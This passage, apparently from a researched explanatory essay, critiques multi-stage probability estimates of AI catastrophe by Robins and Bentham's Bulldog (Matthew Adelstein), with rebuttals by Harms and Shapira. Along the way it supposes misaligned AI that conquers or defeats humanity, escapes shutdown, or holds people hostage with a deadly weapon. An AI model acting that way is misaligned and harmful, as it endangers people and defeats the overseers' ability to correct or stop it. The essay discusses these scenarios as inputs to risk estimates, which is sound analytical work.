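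The factors have other problems. The strongest, 0.2, relies on the 0.12% estimate from the skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study. Robins took their skepticism as typical of superforecasters, but another commenter noted that the researchers had looked for skeptical forecasters. Superforecasters also know that earlier predictions of doom failed, so Robins partly counted those failures twice. A third commenter, a government official, thought Robins vastly overestimated what top officials know about new risks and would have dropped that evidence.

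Adjustments like these would have failed badly in August 2015, when both history and expert forecasts gave reason to doubt that Trump would win the nomination. Robins's first two factors would have turned a 30% chance of winning it into 4.5%. The example shows how much the size of the adjustment matters, and Robins gives little reason for the sizes he chose. It doesn't show that deferring to experts is wrong, because the same factors would also have lowered the chances of many candidates who lost.

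He does better on omitted routes, because he gives a 20% chance that things go badly even after people align the AI. He is less even-handed about the opposite outcome. He lists three ways AI might not try to conquer the universe and adds up their probabilities, but he doesn't break down what people would need to do to stop a misaligned AI in time.

The stages explain little of the difference between his estimate and the 17.42% one. Both authors used the same eleven claims and got similar results from them, 31% and 42%. Their final figures differ by a factor of six, mostly because of the adjustments each author made afterwards.

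Before writing the post, Robins had thought the risk was 1% to 5%. He noticed that his result fell in the middle of that range and warned readers about confirmation bias. Shapira later went through the list with him in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. By then, new research on misbehaving AI models had made Robins more pessimistic about alignment, and his stages gave 38%. The three factors reduced this to about 3%, which matched his gut feeling. Robins could see why this looked like motivated reasoning, but he thought his gut feeling had been based on those factors all along. If he was right, the calculation was not an independent check on his intuition.

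Shapira said that his own list was too imprecise for its items to be multiplied as independent events, and he suspected that a good breakdown would need something like 11,000 items. He also argued that humanity's survival so far is what we would observe whether or not AI was about to destroy it, and Robins agreed that he had been wrong to call this a Bayes factor. Robins then weakened all three factors, to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which raised his estimate to 8%. (Applying them to the odds would give 12%.) He was clearly willing to accept a different result. But the estimate more than doubled within an hour or so, and the change came entirely from the adjustments, not from any of the eleven claims.

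### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

The 2.6% estimate is a more serious attempt and has received more careful criticism. Its author, Bentham's Bulldog, is the blogger Matthew Adelstein, according to the notes for his debate with Shapira, Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026). He estimated the chance of escaping doom at each of five stages: 10% because nobody builds superintelligence, 70% through ordinary training, 70% through better methods, 60% through a shutdown after a near miss, and 20% because the AI is unable to defeat humanity.

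Adelstein defended his probabilities by saying that each one assumes the earlier escapes have failed. Harms checked whether his reasons make the same assumption, and several do not. Adelstein expected better methods to work partly because developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards desired behavior, but he had just assumed that this ordinary training would fail. At the last stage, he suggested that an AI might need to run experiments it could not hide, although he had already assumed that nobody would catch the AI and stop it.

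Harms also made a mistake here. He took "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) to mean one particular technique. In the comments on his reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reader argued that Adelstein had used the term for ordinary alignment methods in general. Harms agreed that he should have considered this and asked. The correction weakens Harms's case against the 70% for ordinary training, since newer methods may work better than the one he criticized. But it makes the double counting worse, because the more methods Adelstein counts as ordinary, the fewer are left that could save humanity at the next stage.

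Harms also asked why ordinary training and better methods were separate stages. Together, Adelstein's two 70% figures imply a 91% chance that developers make AI safe by one or the other. Someone might find each 70% reasonable and still hesitate to say 91%. If she said 80% for the combined stage, the risk would be 5.8%, more than twice Adelstein's overall estimate.

The shutdown stage can be split instead. Harms listed five things that have to go right: the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He then quoted Adelstein's own remark that five stages at 80% each have only about a one in three chance of all happening. If the chance of shutting the AI down is 33% instead of 60%, the total risk is 4.4%.

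Harms objects to this technique elsewhere in his reply, and his own list has its usual weakness. A permanent ban is not strictly necessary, because in the version of this stage that Adelstein approved, people only have to slow development until somebody solves alignment. The 80% figures are also borrowed for the sake of argument. Still, Adelstein had broken down the route to doom but not the routes to safety, and Harms's list shows how much that can matter. Better alignment methods, too, have to be invented in time and used by every important developer, even if they are expensive.

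| Change to Adelstein's estimate | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| One alignment stage, with an 80% chance of success | 5.8% |
| A 33% chance of shutting the AI down | 4.4% |
| Both of these changes | 9.7% |
| Assume that somebody builds superintelligence | 2.9% |
| Assume that somebody builds it and nobody shuts it down | 7.2% |
| Assume that every attempt at alignment fails | 29% |

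The rows that assume somebody builds superintelligence matter because Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about what will happen if anyone builds it, and they hope nobody will. Harms argues that Adelstein doesn't disagree with the book by assigning any particular probability to a ban, whether before or after a near miss. Harms thinks anyone who puts the risk below 5% given that somebody builds superintelligence is overconfident or uninformed. Adelstein's 2.9% is below that threshold, but the 7.2% that remains if nobody shuts the AI down is above it.

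Five stages at even odds would give 3.1%, close to Adelstein's answer. This may be a coincidence, since he gave the stages quite different probabilities and argued for each. But he also appeals to an "outside view" of each step, which would give a low probability for almost any five-step forecast. This part of his case comes closest to a rhetorical device.

Harms challenges this kind of reasoning with the example of surviving superintelligence in every year of a century. A 99% chance of survival each year becomes a 63% chance of death over the century. Matching Adelstein's 2.6% over the same period would require a survival chance of about 99.97% each year. A person who knows nothing special about 2093 has no way to choose between 99% and 99.97%, yet the choice changes the risk over the century by a factor of 24. She should also take into account that humanity would already have survived until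 2092, which suggests that conditions are fairly safe. General uncertainty is not enough to set the probability for one year in a long series or one stage in a long argument.

Past events support Adelstein less than he thought. He distinguishes his case from Silver's forecast by saying that a candidate who gets through the early stages will probably get through the rest. That is easy to say after Trump did it, but Silver didn't think so in August 2015. However, people have predicted the end of humanity many times, and a format that gave those predictions low probabilities would have been right so far.

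Adelstein estimated the risk from misuse separately, but Harms named other omitted routes that have no probability estimate. Even if most AI systems are safe, a single power-hungry one might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill everyone. People might also lose control gradually, by giving up more and more to compete with machines.

There is good evidence that Adelstein would have accepted a different answer. He raised his estimate of the chance that AI could defeat humanity from 70% to 80% after learning that such a system could probably run on a personal computer. He also corrected parts of his review in response to Harms. He didn't need a figure as low as 2.6%, because a 30% risk would have served his argument against the book's near-certainty equally well.

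His estimate is therefore a real one, but it has some faulty inputs and includes one general argument that would make almost anything look unlikely. In the February 2026 debate, Shapira, who puts the risk at 50%, did not change his mind much and was not persuaded himself, but both thought a global pause on AI development might be necessary.

### When the accusation replaces the argument

Calling an estimate a multiple-stage fallacy can be a rhetorical device too. Anyone can make the charge against any small product of probabilities without knowing anything about the stages, and it always pushes the audience's estimate upward. One reader of *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* objected that some outcomes do require several unlikely events, and that naming the fallacy does not make those outcomes more likely.

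In the same comments, Shapira said he had warned Adelstein that the fallacy makes such arguments "almost never work" in complex subjects. He admitted that he could not pin down what was wrong with the stages as Harms did. Until a critic identifies what is wrong with the stages, the audience learns only that he distrusts the method.

Harms spends most of his reply on the individual stages, so he isn't using the accusation to avoid them. His replacement is less helpful. He would keep only two stages, that people might not build superintelligence and that it might turn out fine if they do. With even odds at each stage, the risk is 25%, so his format favors a higher number just as Adelstein's favors a lower one. The format also hides whether someone expects things to turn out fine because alignment is easy, because hard work makes it possible, or because AI can't defeat humanity.

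Most of the gap between Adelstein's estimate and the book's view comes from different beliefs about alignment and shutdown, which an argument about format leaves out. Merging the alignment stages and splitting the shutdown stage raises his estimate of the risk from 2.6% to 9.7%, even with figures chosen to favor Harms. If alignment is bound to fail, the estimate rises to 29% without either change. If people also have only a 10% chance of shutting the AI down, it reaches 65%. Harms calls his disagreement with Adelstein about training the "least tractable" of all, which makes it tempting to argue about fallacies instead.

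A critic who thinks a stage is wrong can propose a different number, give a reason, and recalculate the total. If the total hardly changes, the main disagreement is about something else. Shapira gave reasons to doubt Robins's 30% chance that intelligence brings moral goodness. He pointed out that some psychopaths are highly intelligent and never become moral, and asked why an AI would learn anything except what its training rewards. Robins said he could plausibly be argued down to 20% or even 15%, but would first want to hear from someone who believed the opposite. At 15%, the chance that intelligence doesn't bring moral goodness would rise from 70% to 85%, an increase of about a fifth.
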